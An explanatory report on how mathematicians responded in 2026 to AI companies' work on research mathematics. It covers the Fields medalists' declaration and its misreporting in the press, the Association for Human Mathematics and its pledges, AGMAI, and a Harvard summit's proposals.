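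Caixin also prints a long passage in quotation marks that reads like a summary of several paragraphs. In it, the medalists say that AI will destroy the soil in which ideas grow if left unchecked, and will cause a crisis of plagiarism and authorship. The original says that mass production "could" destroy fertile ground, and that hasty announcements raise "questions" about plagiarism. Readers of only the Chinese version would think the medalists were much more certain than they were.

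*Le Monde* avoided these problems by publishing the whole text in French. The medalists had named no company, theorem or example, which made such headlines more likely in other outlets. Editors needed a recent event to explain why the letter mattered, and OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days earlier.

Some coverage of that proof was also misleading. 机器之心 wrote that the Clay Mathematics Institute's standard version of the problem has no external force, but two of the four official statements allow one, and OpenAI proved both. Readers who didn't know this might conclude that OpenAI had solved an easier problem and presented it as the famous one, an accusation the medalists never made.

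### The panel in Heidelberg

Four mathematicians discussed AI on 15 September at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in Germany, where young researchers meet prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists. Tony Feng moderated the panel. The four had very different connections with the companies:

- **Peter Scholze** had signed the declaration and does mathematics without AI.
- **Michael Harris** had helped to write the Leiden Declaration and was a prominent critic of the companies' publicity.
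- **Jacob Tsimerman** had joined OpenAI's safety team in July and was not among the initial signatories.
- **Geordie Williamson**, of the University of Sydney, had worked with Google DeepMind on a project that used machine learning to find patterns in algebra.

The panel discussed the rapid rise of AI in mathematics, but Live Science covered it under the headline *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. The headline focuses on one company and one theorem. Its quotation marks around "solution" also suggest that the proof might be wrong, although by then OpenAI had published a version that passed a Lean check. The fiercest arguments were about the company's conduct.

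According to Live Science, the panellists took the stage with some discomfort, because mathematics usually moves too slowly and obscurely to interest the mainstream media. The article also lists AI's work from the previous year, including formal checks of two Fields Medal-winning proofs. Many mathematicians also welcomed work of this kind, which can make a human result more reliable without taking a problem away from anyone.

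### The Association for Human Mathematics

A new organisation, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), went much further than the medalists. Its launch announcement, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), appeared on the blog Proofs and Prompts on 12 September, the day after the declaration. The blog had received the text on 11 September, and Howlett reports that the effort was under way before the Navier–Stokes news. The association was therefore not a reaction to the declaration, though both drew on the same discontent. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, one of the declaration's early signatories, told Howlett that people had felt for some time that the relationship between mathematics and AI companies was "both harmful and short-sighted".

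The AHM's communications group signed the announcement, which names no founders and says that mathematicians at all career stages run the organisation collectively. Howlett describes many of its founders as at the top of their subject. Above all, the association wants to defend mathematicians and their subject against AI companies, which it accuses of increasingly harming the discipline, the environment and society. Its working groups are developing policies on teaching, hiring and journals.

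Membership is free and public, and it comes with obligations. According to Association for Human Mathematics' *Members*, everyone who joins makes two commitments, and a third is optional:

1. Members do not give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity.
2. Members do not publish mathematical texts that AI models have generated. This covers papers, referee reports, lecture notes, teaching materials and books.
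3. Members of the "AI-free caucus" also find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting AI tools.

The required commitments allow more use of AI than it may first appear. A member outside the caucus can ask ChatGPT for a proof and publish it, as long as she writes the paper herself. She can also pay OpenAI for a subscription. It is less clear whether she can put her unpublished drafts into a chatbot, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did with Codex, because that might count as giving a company mathematical knowledge.

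The rule about companies is stricter. It would have prohibited Tao's appearance in OpenAI's promotional video and Tsimerman's job. It would probably also prohibit the work of AGMAI, the group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, even though its members are unpaid and independent. Hairer, who joined AGMAI after signing the medalists' declaration, could not easily have joined the AHM as well.

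The Association for Human Mathematics also disagrees with the medalists about the source of the danger. The medalists complain about what the companies do, but accept that AI could improve genuine mathematical study. The association considers AI tools themselves "a fundamental threat to scientific practice and mathematical understanding". It argues that progress requires human expertise, which people develop by writing and thinking carefully, and that people will lose this expertise if machines write the mathematics and other machines read it.

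This helps to explain why all members must promise to do their own writing, including the minority who may still use AI to search for proofs. The experiments with programmers, who understood less of the code they had not written themselves, give the rule some support. But a mathematician can understand a proof thoroughly and still want help putting it into good English. The rule will probably be hardest for people who have to publish in a second language.

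The launch announcement urges mathematicians who think corporate AI will be "a democratizing force" to look around, talk to colleagues and think again. It gives no argument against their view, which some evidence supports. Amateurs such as Liam Price have used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problems, but amateurs will gain much less if companies keep their strongest models private.

In early October the Association for Human Mathematics had 808 members, 532 of them in the AI-free caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). That is about one member for every eight signatories of the medalists' declaration. The difference is unsurprising, since signing the declaration did not require anyone to change how they worked.

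A headline on the French site Developpez.com, *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, also exaggerated. It says that more than a thousand mathematicians had promised not to use AI in their research, but only about two-thirds of the organisation's members had done so. The site misnamed the organisation the "Association of Human Mathematicians".

### The call to stop working with OpenAI

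On 7 October, the day after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Its communications group wrote in *Statements* (2026), "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and called the release of so many files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship.

The group also accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" because it had rejected AGMAI's request that companies not test advanced problems on internal models. "Total" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI had followed some of AGMAI's other advice.

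After one day, the AHM also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced mathematics, though nobody could have studied more than a small part of the collection by then. The group could reasonably object to OpenAI publishing the papers without reading them all, but it could not yet know whether they contained important new ideas.

AHM members had already promised not to work with any AI company, so the call was addressed to everyone else. The association grew by about a quarter between early October and 21 October, as 200 people joined. The call may have attracted some of them, but others may have been reacting to OpenAI's release instead.

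Leading experts still worked with OpenAI after the call. By 26 October, two of the computer scientists who had formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis were helping the company organise the study of its disproof. According to Actu Alt Plus, OpenAI was also funding a programme at the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics. The site recommended watching how many researchers joined the programme.

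A boycott could also worsen the problem that concerns the medalists, who fear that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless willing mathematicians develop them. If the best specialists refuse to help OpenAI explain its results, more of those results may remain in a form that people cannot use. Mathematicians can avoid part of this problem by studying published proofs independently, as Lei and Ren did with Navier–Stokes, but only those who cooperate with the company can influence how it presents a proof before release.

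On the other hand, cooperation makes OpenAI's current approach easier to sustain. A company that can always find experts to explain its rough papers has less reason to write better ones. If enough specialists refused, OpenAI would have to choose between improving its papers and publishing results that few people understood. The AHM's strategy could work this way, but only with far more support from the experts OpenAI needs most. Actu Alt Plus points out that membership is an individual's public promise and does not bind any journal or university.

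### What the companies did

OpenAI's most concrete response to the declaration was to approach mathematicians, who formed AGMAI as a result. AGMAI gave mathematicians a way to comment on haste, citations and credit. It did not resolve the medalists' objection to benchmarking, because OpenAI still said it needed to test its models on open problems.

OpenAI had already given way on a smaller matter. On 10 September, the day before the declaration, it withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology after researchers there criticised it, 机器之心 reports. Public criticism could therefore influence OpenAI when it had little to lose, but it would have lost much more by giving up tests on famous problems.

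Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, answered the medalists in Proofs and Prompts and predicted that their objections "will not age well". The board of the French Mathematical Society criticised OpenAI by name, which the medalists had not done.

### Should mathematicians change first?

Replying in Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan completely agreed that mathematics is about understanding, and thought the best papers both prove a result and teach readers a new way to see why it is true. But the declaration left him "completely dissatisfied" because of what it left out. He thought 25 Fields medalists acting together had a great chance to change how universities reward mathematicians, and that they had wasted it.

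He also questioned the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving in other ways. His objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to base human careers on what AI currently does badly. It is less damaging to the medalists' concern about students, because even a perfect explanation helps only people who take the time to learn from it. But it weakens their prediction about ideas from AI. If a model can find a proof, simplify it and write a good textbook chapter, mathematicians may have to do much less to bring its ideas to life.

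Six weeks after the declaration, the mathematicians who met at Harvard made some of the proposals that Doğan had found missing. The summit's report from Harvard CMSA says the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is changing fast, and academic incentives must change with it. It includes suggestions that departments could adopt immediately for reviewing research and hiring staff. The participants admitted that many of these changes might create more work for professors at first, but thought the changes were especially important for students and younger colleagues.

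They also wanted universities, companies and government agencies to build "sustained partnerships, guided by the mathematics community". Some of the participants worked in industry, which may have made this easier to agree on. Their conditions were that collaborations should focus on people, particularly trainees, and that humans should decide the future direction of mathematics. They did not explain what mathematicians should do if a company ignores their guidance.

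| | View of AI in mathematics | Working with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The medalists' declaration | Could help genuine study, but the companies' push is harmful | Sets no rule |
| Association for Human Mathematics | A fundamental threat | Members promise not to |
| AGMAI | Can improve papers, but companies must publish responsibly | Advises them without pay |
| Harvard CMSA | A source of new opportunities that needs careful handling | Recommends lasting partnerships |

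By November, mathematicians who avoid AI had a nickname, "AI vegans". It appears in Jennifer Chu's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (2026), which describes a panel at MIT that included Buckmaster, Bryna Kra, Michael Hopkins and Jacopo Borga. They discussed the quality of AI mathematics, the pressure on research norms and the opportunities for mathematicians, whether or not they embrace AI. The nickname fits the AHM's AI-free caucus, but not the other third of its members, who can use AI for research as long as they do their own writing.
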